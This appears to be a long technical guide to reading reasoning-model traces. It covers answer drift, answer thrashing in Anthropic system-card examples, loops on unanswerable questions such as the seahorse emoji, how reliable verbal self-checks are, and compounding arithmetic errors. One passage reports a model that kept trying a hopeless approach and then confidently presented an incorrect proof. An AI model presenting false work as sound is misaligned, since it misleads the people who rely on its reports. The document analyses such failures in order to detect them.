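At high effort, the model takes longer to reach its wrong answer, even though the answer first appears at a smaller percentage of the trace, because average reasoning length on SimpleQA grew more than eightfold. If a low-effort trace has 500 tokens, the wrong answer first appears after about 230. In a high-effort trace of 4,000 tokens, it first appears 17.2% of the way through, after about 690. The model then writes about 3,300 more tokens, compared with 270 at low effort. This leaves more room for repeats, so the higher count doesn't show that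 the answer recurs at a higher rate.

Of the new wrong answers at high effort on SimpleQA, 95% were to questions that the model had declined to answer at lower effort. This supports the researchers' main point that longer reasoning makes the model more willing to answer without making it better informed. Repeating the same answer to a factual question (A A A A) is therefore no sign that the answer is right, even if the wording becomes more confident each time.

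### Correct answers that the model gives up

Lee and colleagues define answer drift as a sequence of answers in which the last is wrong but an earlier one was right. Detecting drift requires knowing the correct answer, so a tester can measure it on a benchmark but can't use it to decide when to stop a model on a new problem.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tried to find the length at which a model starts to lose more correct answers than it gains. They used budget forcing to run a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems at 32 thinking budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They report that from about 7,000 tokens onwards, answers change from right to wrong between one budget and the next (a negative flip) more often than from wrong to right (a positive flip).

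The published flip counts contradict the paper's own accuracy figures. The paper reports 43 positive flips and 61 negative ones from 8,000 tokens to the end, so accuracy should fall, but it rises from 53.8% to 54.9%. Each count is also supposed to include every flip from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should never grow as the starting point moves later. But the count of negative flips grows from 31 to 83, and the 83 is for a starting point of 16,000 tokens, where no flips remain to count. The crossover at 7,000 tokens is therefore unreliable, and so is the finding that frequent changes of answer were the best single predictor of a negative flip, with a correlation of 0.78.

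The accuracy figures alone support only the more modest conclusion that the model gained very little after 8,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens, and the 0.9-point drop after that equals about half a problem out of 60.

Zhou and colleagues also read 80 negative flips and sorted them into categories that are useful for annotating a sequence. In 54 cases, the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In one of these, it had correctly counted 220 possibilities, then decided it had overcounted and changed the total to 198. In 16 cases, it tried a second valid method but made a mistake in it. The other 10 had degraded output.

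Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, also loses correct answers on multiple-choice questions. Testers cut its traces at several points and forced an answer at each. On 179 of 1,198 questions (14.9%), the model chose the correct option at some point but ended on a wrong one. The share was 12.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 28.8% on the harder GPQA Diamond.

Many of these lost correct answers may have been lucky guesses. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that guessed at random at each of nine points would have a better than 90% chance of picking the correct option at least once. When the testers reran the questions with a loss, 46.8% showed a loss again, but this could simply mean that those questions are hard. In about a quarter of the reruns, the model gave the correct option a probability above 0.9 before losing it, which is better evidence that it wasn't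 just guessing. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is much less likely, and a lost answer is stronger evidence that the model had found the solution.

### Answer thrashing

In some traces, the model works out one answer but keeps writing another, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives an example from training in which the model has to find the area of a triangle. The model reaches the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but writes S = 48. It rechecks the calculation, gets 24, and writes 48 again. The model then writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later attributes the error to a demon. It continues to alternate between the two answers, and its final response correctly derives 24 but boxes 48.

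The correct answer is 24. But the answer key used in training had 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong answer keys, and used two methods to look for a memorised answer inside the model:

- **An attribution graph** traces an output back through features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers have linked to a concept or a likely output. The graph led from the written "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem.
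- **An activation oracle** is a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. For a token in the problem statement, it produced text about a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

The most informative detail is that the feature was active before the model had calculated anything, so the calculation can't have produced it. The oracle's description is consistent with this, but a language model wrote it and it could be wrong. Together with the known error in the answer key, this evidence makes memorisation a convincing explanation for this trace. Suppressing the feature and checking whether the model then writes 24 would be a stronger test.

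Memorisation also explains why the model can't correct itself by recalculating. The problem statement stays in the input for the whole trace, so it can keep activating the memorised answer each time the model is about to state a result. Each 48 the model writes probably also makes the next one more likely, as in the loops described earlier. In the extracts Anthropic prints, the calculations give 24 and nothing supports 48. It therefore helps to note whether a calculation leads to each answer, because the sequence of answers alone would look like a conflict between two derivations.

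Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) estimates that thrashing occurs in around 0.01% of training transcripts. That is about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. In most cases the model recovers and gives the correct response. Occasionally it returns an empty answer instead, such as a list with no items.

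In the April card, Anthropic also broadens its explanation of thrashing to memorised sequences in general, because some episodes involved variable names in code, where no wrong answer key could be responsible. A familiar stretch of code could make one variable name very likely where another is correct.

According to both cards, thrashing should be rare outside training. This is plausible where the cause is a wrong answer key, because a user's problem would have to match one of the mislabelled training problems. It is less obvious for memorised code, since users often ask for code that resembles common patterns.

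Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, has no section on answer thrashing. It instead reports rates of repeated frustration or anxiety, sustained uncertainty and frustrated outbursts in training, all lower than for Claude Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes at least part of the improvement to its efforts to reduce such behaviour. These categories would include the triangle trace, but they also cover other kinds of difficulty and would exclude thrashing in neutral language. The lower rates therefore don't show that thrashing became rarer.

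### Questions with no answer to reach

The April card also describes a run in which Mythos Preview was asked to prove an algebraic inequality that can't be proved. The model soon noticed that the problem left something unspecified but tried to prove the inequality anyway. It wrote several times that it was stuck, announced that it was giving up, and kept going. Eventually it set the free variables to zero, which turns the inequality into a trivial special case. It tried versions of this approach 56 times and then confidently presented an incorrect proof.

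Showing that an inequality holds when the variables are zero doesn't show that it holds for other values, so repeating this approach could never have produced a proof. A grader that accepts only a proof gives the model no credit for reporting that the statement can't be proved as written, and training with the same rule would discourage that response.

In another case, the question has an answer but the method can't reach it. The Opus 4.6 card shows the model trying to evaluate an integral, I, by expressing it in terms of itself:

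I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4) = π²/3 − π²/3 + I = I

The last line is true for every value of I, so it contains no information about the integral. The model wrote that this was "another tautology" and that every approach led back to the start. A script that extracts candidate answers would find none in such a trace, but the tester can instead list the approaches and count how often each one recurs.

The best-known example is much simpler. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse, but in 2025 people found that several chatbots would go into a loop when asked for one. Typically, a chatbot wrote that the emoji existed, printed a tropical fish, wrote that this was wrong, printed a horse, apologised, and continued with shells, dragons and more fish. Some replies went on for pages.

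The likely explanation is that a model can combine the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji" internally, just as it does for "octopus" and "emoji", but only the octopus has tokens that display the right picture. For the seahorse, the highest scores go to related emoji, such as a fish or a horse. The model can detect the mismatch only after the wrong emoji is in the text, and it then tries again to produce the same nonexistent emoji. The false information that there is a seahorse emoji probably comes from the training data, since many people remember one too.

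As in the triangle trace, the model writes something and then calls it a mistake. In that trace the model could have written 24, and sometimes did, but here it could not have produced the seahorse emoji however long it tried.

### Telling the causes apart

Similar sequences can have different causes, and a small change to the problem often separates them.

Changing a problem's numbers so that the correct answer changes can test whether the model has memorised an answer. If the triangle problem led to −½S = −15, the correct answer would be 30. A model that still writes 48 is recalling it. If it alternates between 30 and 60, it is more likely to be making an arithmetic error that doubles the result. If the error disappears, the new numbers may have stopped the model from recognising the problem, which also fits memorisation but is weaker evidence. Forcing an answer before any reasoning, as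 described earlier, is another quick test.

Two conflicting derivations can be checked by applying both methods to a case small enough to list. The invented trace on divisibility by 22 alternated between 4,608 and 1,152. With only the digits 1 to 4, the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 5, and four arrangements are divisible by 22: 1342, 2134, 3124 and 4312. The method behind 4,608 gives 2 × 2! × 2! = 8 because it includes odd numbers. The method behind 1,152 puts the largest digit in an even position and gives 1 × 1 × 1! × 2! = 2, because it leaves out 1342 and 4312, where that digit is in an odd position. Both methods are wrong, so asking the model to choose between its two answers would not have helped.

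**No reachable answer.** The tester can replace the question with a similar one that has a known answer, such as the octopus instead of the seahorse, or the inequality with its missing condition restored. If the loop stops, the original question was probably the cause. If the model still loops, the tester should look for a fault in the model's method, as with the integral. Some benchmark questions, like the blocked grid in LoopBench, have no solution, so the problem is worth checking before running this test.

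## Judging whether verbal self-checks catch mistakes

Models often write a self-check between one answer in a trace and the next. In this passage, which begins with something like "let me double-check", the model verifies or reconsiders its work in words. A self-check is evidence about an answer only if it would probably have turned out differently had the answer been wrong, and many self-checks would have confirmed the answer either way.

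### Four kinds of self-check

The easiest self-check to write repeats the derivation. In the invented trace that counted 4,608 arrangements divisible by 22, the recount multiplied the same factors and reached the same total. Repeating the multiplication could expose an arithmetic slip, but not the actual mistake, which was counting arrangements that are odd, as half of them are.

Substituting the answer back tests it against the original conditions. In the triangle problem, where the model kept writing 48, the equation was −½S = −12. Putting S = 48 into it gives −24, so one line is enough to reject 48. A count can't be substituted into an equation, but the model can test a single case that its method includes. The method that gave 4,608 includes 32475861, whose two digit sums are both 18, but which isn't divisible by 22 because it ends in 1. Substitution can still miss a wrong answer if the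 model set up the equation wrongly, because the answer may satisfy that equation.

Solving the problem by another method takes longer and can catch more mistakes. Counting separately for each last digit gives 2,304, which contradicts 4,608. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence if they could share a mistake. For example, if a model omits the factor of 2 in 22, any correct way of counting multiples of 11 will give 4,608.

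The model can also drop its approach and start a different one. That may well be the right choice, but it tests the old answer only if the model finishes the new solution and compares the two answers.

### Why a repeated derivation repeats the error

When a model derives a result again, it reads the same question, so whatever made the wrong step likely the first time is still there, and the wrong step is now in the text too. Models also tend to repeat errors when they return to a similar decision, as the star-graph experiments showed.

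Models can still favor their own wrong answers after the earlier text is removed. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images. Each model saw wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of comparable errors of its own. The size of the effect could be different in mathematics, but the errors a model makes when solving problems probably overlap with those it misses when checking there too.

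Checks are also worse at finding omissions than incorrect statements. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could detect flaws inserted into chains of reasoning. Both models and people found omissions harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts, probably because an omission leaves no incorrect statement to notice. The odd numbers in 4,608 are an error of this kind, since every line of the calculation is correct but a condition is missing.

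### What a weak check is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems, gets 300 wrong and then checks every answer. The check has a 5% false-alarm rate, so it rejects 35 of the 700 correct answers. The table compares a check that catches 80% of the errors with one that catches 10%.

| | Catches 80% | Catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 | 30 |
| Correct answers flagged | 35 | 35 |
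| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | 87% | 46% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 60 | 270 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 8% | 29% |

The weak check flags more correct answers than wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, 29% are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers before checking. Yet 935 of the 1,000 answers pass, so a reader who skims the traces will mostly see successful verifications.

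Both columns could describe the same model checking in different ways. Suppose 30 of the 300 errors are chance slips, such as a miscopied digit, and the other 270 come from misreading a condition. If the model checks by repeating its derivation, it catches the 30 slips but misreads the condition again and confirms the other 270 errors. Checking by substitution or a second method may catch most of those 270.

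Repeating the weak check doesn't make up for this, because five repetitions of the same derivation still catch only the 30 slips. Five independent checks that each caught 10% of the errors would together catch about 123 of the 300. Repetition can also add false alarms. If each repetition has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a correct answer, the model rejects about 158 of the 700 correct answers at least once in five repetitions.

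A model can get a question wrong because it distrusts a correct answer it has already found. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) examined four models' reasoning on Japanese riddles and counted the cases in which a model found the right answer but failed to endorse it. The share of wrong answers that fit this pattern ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview to 39% for Grok 4.

### Checks after the first answer

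Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often later text changes an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

To locate the answers, the researchers gave another model, gpt-oss-120b, the problem and the trace with its lines numbered. The model listed every line that stated an answer or was one trivial step away from one, without judging whether the answer was right. Human annotators approved about 94% of the 426 answers it found in 100 traces. A program then marked each answer right or wrong, and the researchers compared each one with the next.

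Over 90% of the passages between answers were confirmatory, meaning the model either kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. For most models, fewer than 2% of the passages turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The 2% figure makes the checks look worse than they are, because most first answers were already right and there was nothing to correct. The fairer question is how many of the wrong first answers end up right. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues publish for first and final answers allow a rough estimate. Here they are, averaged over the eight models:

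| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers fixed (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 42% |

The last column is the gain in accuracy divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. It somewhat understates the share of wrong answers the models fixed, because they also changed some right answers to wrong ones.

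On the AIME, the models corrected very few wrong first answers in the text that followed. They did far better on MATH-500, where the problems are easier and mistakes may therefore be easier to find. The format of the answers could also matter. When the answer is a fraction or an expression, a model can gain a point by completing or rewriting an answer it had essentially found.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, suggest that formatting can account for many of the corrections self-checks seem to make. They looked at what DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did after giving an answer. R1's checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks largely repeated the earlier reasoning.

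These two studies leave out any checks the model made before its first answer, though most of the trace can come before that answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,700 tokens before its first answer and 3,700 after it.

### Rechecks during the working

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, used GPT-5 to label every step in the traces of four reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems. Reflective steps, in which the model commented on or questioned its own reasoning, often made up a third of the trace or more. The researchers split these steps into rechecks, which test an earlier result by recalculating it or comparing it with a condition, and rethinks, which revise the approach. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks.

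Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. As with the previous study, this is expected if most of the results were right. All four models also reflected most on MATH-500, the easiest set in which the labels allowed a comparison with the AIME, so the amount of checking is a poor guide to how much checking a problem needs.

The researchers next tried suppressing rechecks. A small classifier detected sentences that began a recheck, and the software inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking and that the model should move on. When it did this for every recheck, traces became 11% to 13% shorter on average, but accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model, so some of the rechecks must have helped.

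A selective version looked up the 30 most similar cases in a collection of 10,000 earlier rechecks and suppressed the new recheck only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This saved about 8% to 9% of the tokens. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B and fell by 0.9 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The abstract reports savings of up to 20.3%, but that figure comes from suppressing every recheck by Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The selective version saved 16.8% there.

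There is some reason to doubt the 85% to 95% figure. GPT-5 labelled about 30% of the rechecks in the collection as necessary, meaning that they found or corrected an error. These rechecks came from older contest problems, and the researchers had thrown out unclear cases, so the two samples aren't directly comparable. But the share of rechecks that find an error could plausibly be from 5% to 30%, depending on the problems and the labelling.

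### Better results on single steps

The strongest evidence for self-checks comes from *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which represents 1,260 traces as graphs showing which earlier steps each step uses, verifies or contradicts. The traces came from five models, three of them reasoning models, working on AIME problems, science questions and debating topics. On average, each trace contained 19.1 checks on a recent step and 6.1 checks on a final answer.

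When a check led the model to explicitly correct a step, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of the replacements. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% compared with 5%). This improvement happens before the point where Kang and colleagues start measuring.

The figures cover only checks that ended in an explicit correction, so they can't show how many errors the models missed. If 64% of the original steps and 84% of the replacements were right, at least 48% of the corrections replaced a step that was already right with another right one, and so weren't needed. Between 20% and 36% turned a wrong step into a right one. Another model judged each step using only the earlier steps connected to it, so it may have misjudged some.

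Correcting a step doesn't always affect the answer. In the reasoning models' traces, about 80% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Only 14.4% of the wrong steps led to a wrong answer.

The wording of a self-check gives some indication of whether a step is right. On the AIME and the science questions, steps were right 78.1% of the time when the reasoning models commented on them favourably, 66.2% when the comment was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. A reader can use these comments to decide which steps to check first. They are much too unreliable to settle whether a step is right, since the models approved many wrong steps and almost half of the steps they criticised were correct.

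Models can also recover from errors that someone else inserts into their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found this even in models without reasoning training, which sometimes stated the correction and sometimes continued correctly without mentioning it. This kind of test probably overstates how well models correct themselves, because the inserted errors aren't ones the model was inclined to make, and models accept their own errors much more readily.

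### Asking for a diagnosis

Chen, Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the checks. They took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut each trace just after the wrong answer first appeared. They then instructed the model, with examples, to identify what had caused the error, consider what would have happened if it had chosen differently, and adjust its strategy. The model reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases (69%).

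This rate is much higher than that of unprompted checks, but every answer in the test was wrong. Asking the model to explain an error also tells it that there is one, which it wouldn't know on a new problem. The researchers report no test on correct answers and no comparison with asking the model to try again. In the example with 1,000 problems, fixing 69% of the wrong answers would add 208 correct answers, but the prompt would cancel that gain if it also led the model to abandon 30% of its 700 correct answers. Anyone who uses such a prompt should therefore test it on correct answers too.

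### When an unreliable check still helps

In theory, a check can improve reasoning even if it misses most errors. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove this for a simplified problem that takes n steps:

- The model proposes a correct next step with probability μ.
- The check wrongly accepts a bad step with probability e₊ and wrongly rejects a good one with probability e₋.
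- After a rejection, the model tries again from the same position, as many times as it needs.
- Once the check has accepted a bad step, the model can no longer reach the right answer.

Without the check, the model solves the problem with probability μⁿ. With the check, an attempt at a step can end in three ways. The check accepts a good step with probability μ(1 − e₋), accepts a bad one with probability (1 − μ)e₊, and otherwise sends the model back to try again. The probability that the step it finally accepts is good is therefore

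μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

For μ strictly between 0 and 1, this is greater than μ exactly when e₋ + e₊ is less than 1. The check therefore helps as long as it accepts good steps more often than bad ones. If the error rates add up to exactly 1, the check changes nothing, and if they add up to more, it does harm.

The weak check in the table meets this condition, since it accepts 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, and these rates sum to 0.95. If each problem is a single step, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.1% with this check, up from 70%, and 91.7% with the check that catches 80% of errors.

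The theorem assumes that each new attempt is as good as the first. But in a real trace, the model usually got the problem wrong for a reason, and the rejected attempt stays in the text it reads. Suppose trying again fixes one in five of the flagged wrong answers and spoils one in five of the flagged right ones. The strong check then fixes 48 answers and spoils 7. The weak check fixes 6 and spoils 7, so the model would do slightly better without it.

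Yu and colleagues give a stricter condition for attempts that get worse. Let k be the smallest ratio between the chance of producing and accepting a good step on one attempt and the same chance on the attempt before. Then the check is certain to help if

e₋ / (k(1 − μ)) + e₊ < 1

where e₋ and μ are the values for the first attempt and e₊ is the highest value over all attempts. With μ = 0.7 and k = 0.8, the left side is 0.41 for the strong check and 1.11 for the weak one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the weak check might still help, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

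The theorem also assumes an unlimited budget. On average, a step takes 1 / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊] attempts. With μ = 0.7 and e₊ = 0.2, this is 1.4 attempts if the check rejects 5% of good steps and 2.4 if it rejects half of them. A check that rejects too many good steps can therefore satisfy the condition and still use up the token budget before the model finishes.

A second part of the theorem covers going back to earlier positions after several rejections. On long enough problems, this beats simply trying again if the check rejects steps from dead ends more often than steps from sound positions, and if the model makes more than 1/(1 − α) attempts before it goes back. Here α is the rejection rate at sound positions.

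The researchers tested the theory on networks with 1 million to 16 million parameters, trained only on multiplication or Sudoku. Checking improved accuracy on the harder problems except in the smallest networks. Going back to an earlier step helped in Sudoku but not in multiplication. A wrong Sudoku board often visibly breaks a rule, such as by having two 7s in the same row, while finding an error in a partial product requires recalculating it. The same is true when models reason in words, which makes long arithmetic one of the hardest things for them to check without tools.

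### What reinforcement learning has changed

Before reasoning models, researchers usually studied self-correction by asking a model to review an answer it had already given. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. A reply, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), argued that self-correction works with unbiased prompts and a temperature of zero. It tested four models on six datasets and gave no error bars.

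Models trained with reinforcement learning now often check their work without being asked, but it is less clear whether the training has made them better at finding errors. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 percentage points, while the gain from later checks grew by only 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

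In the small multiplication networks, reinforcement learning made the check reject fewer correct steps but accept more incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of attempts in training. A false rejection uses up an attempt, so a lenient check can get more reward than a strict one even if it is no better at distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones.

Training a model directly to judge answers works better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models in two ways. One version earned rewards for solving problems, and the other only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. The researchers then had each version judge solutions written by another model:

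| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The researchers conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve a model's ability to check solutions to the same degree. The table supports this for the two smaller models but not for the largest, where both kinds of training helped about equally. The models trained to judge solutions solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, using far fewer tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the models trained to judge averaged 38.4% with 1,152 tokens per response, compared with 38.9% and 4,458 tokens for those trained to solve.

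MiniMax-M2, a newer model, shows signs of progress. When Chen, Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis on it, correct traces contained a larger share of self-monitoring than incorrect ones, which was not the case for R1. This is only a correlation, and the model still rarely explained why something had gone wrong. These comparisons all use open models from 2025 or earlier, so frontier models in late 2026 may check themselves considerably better.

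### Telling a useful check from a formulaic one

Phrases such as "let me verify" can introduce either an independent check or a repeat of the earlier working, so the reader has to look at what follows them. The most useful sign of an independent check is new information, such as a value put back into the original equation, a small case counted by hand, or a condition from the question that the first derivation didn't use. If the check only reuses numbers and steps from the earlier working, getting the same answer again adds little evidence that it is correct.

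When a useful check finds a problem, it identifies where the problem is and what caused it. In one trace that Chen, Wu and colleagues print, R1's check found that its coordinates gave a whole triangle an area of 81, while the question gave part of the same triangle an area of 288. R1 traced the conflict to the coordinates, which were only meant for drawing the figure, and started again without them. In a formulaic check, the model writes "that doesn't seem right" and starts again without finding the cause, which can lead to the oscillation described earlier.

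The reader should then check whether the next calculation uses the correction. A correct objection has no effect if that calculation leaves it out, as when the recount returned to 4,608.

A tester who can edit traces can also test a check directly, by cutting the trace just before the check begins, changing the result to a wrong one, and letting the model continue. If the model confirms the altered result as readily as the original, the check is formulaic. Catching the altered result is weaker evidence than confirming it, because the tester inserted the error and models find other people's errors more easily than their own.

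To measure a model's checks across a benchmark, the tester can take 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones from the model's own traces and count how many of each the model later rejects. The tester should report the two rates separately, because a model that rejects everything catches every error. Samples of this size are enough to tell a strong check from a weak one. For example, if the model rejects 5 of the 50 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 4% to 21%.

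## Locating arithmetic and bookkeeping errors that accumulate

In a long calculation, one miscopied digit can spoil every line that uses it, and a trace with hundreds of lines has many places where this can happen. When a run fails or stalls, the tester needs to know which line contains the first error and whether a calculator would have prevented the failure.

### A simple model of accumulating errors

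Suppose a task takes n steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability e, regardless of what came before. The probability of a faultless run, which the Tower of Hanoi table gave for several numbers of moves, is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If errors are independent, a model with a 1% error rate per step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. With a 0.1% error rate, it has about the same chance of completing 1,000 steps, so making errors ten times rarer allows about ten times as many steps.

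The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument famous in March 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models produce each token from the ones before it. In LeCun's version, every token might take the output permanently outside the set of correct answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that models routinely write coherent texts of thousands of tokens. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining the text, only about one in 23,000 texts of 1,000 tokens would be coherent.

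Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them.

When errors cluster, an error-free run is more likely than the formula predicts. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its problems and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but 57% of its 100-step runs are error-free, compared with the 37% that the formula predicts. An error rate that rises during a run makes an error-free run less likely than predicted.

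Recovery matters even more. The LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer. If the model repairs a share c of its errors before anything depends on them, the formula becomes

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

If a model makes an error in 1% of steps (e = 1%), correcting 80% of those errors (c = 80%) raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to about 82%. But 80% is optimistic. The AIME results in the previous section suggest that models fix only a few percent of their wrong first answers, although they probably catch more errors in individual steps.

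### How earlier mistakes lead to more

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests the assumption that the error rate is constant. The researchers separate planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out), and give the model the plan and all the facts it needs, so that only execution can fail. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 41 and the next word is worth −17, the model should answer 24.

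Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, did this task without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

The researchers also scored each update separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the runs went on, so the models were making new errors more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

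To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which points to the length of the text. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the more errors the researchers put into the history, the more new errors the models made, and larger size didn't prevent this. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the experiment shows that earlier errors cause later ones. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

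Qwen3's thinking mode stopped earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning taught these models to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh.

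The wrong answers in this experiment were in earlier turns, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models can ignore a mistake in the middle of a single long chain of thought. Such a mistake stays in the text the model is still extending.

Reasoning did greatly increase how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

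| Model | Words added in one turn | Uncorrected errors, if the rate were constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.8. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't handle more than six words. Addition is an easy test, though, because the model can add the numbers in any order or in small groups, while in many calculations each step needs the result of the one before.

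### Multiplication without a calculator

Multiplying two k-digit numbers by the school method takes k² single-digit products, followed by long additions. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 40 pairs of numbers at each length and sampled six traces per pair, at temperature 1 with a budget of 32,000 tokens. R1 was always right for numbers of up to six digits. Results were mixed from seven to eleven digits, and beyond twelve it almost always failed.

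In the middle range, accuracy rose with trace length and then fell considerably in the longest traces, as it had on contest problems. The researchers suggest that in very long traces the model either keeps trying a wrong approach or rejects a correct answer after a faulty check.

A constant error rate doesn't fit these results well. Multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36 digit products, and multiplying two 13-digit numbers takes 169. If R1 got 99% of the six-digit problems right, a constant error rate per product would predict 95% accuracy at 13 digits. Either the actual work grows much faster than the number of products, or the error rate rises with length.

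*A model of errors in transformers* proposes a mechanism for a rising error rate. At each token, the model has to attend to a few relevant digits and ignore the rest. Small errors in attention add up over the length of the task, and the model writes a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold. On short tasks the total almost never gets that far. The formula has two fitted constants, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

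accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant error rate, with both set to give 50% accuracy at length 100.

| Length of task | Constant error rate | Threshold formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

A model that follows the threshold formula looks flawless on short problems and then deteriorates quickly, as R1 did. Testing only short problems would therefore overestimate how long a problem the model can solve. In tests on eight tasks and three models, using 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted most of the results well. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on plain addition at all, perhaps because the model used different methods for problems of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula fitted again.

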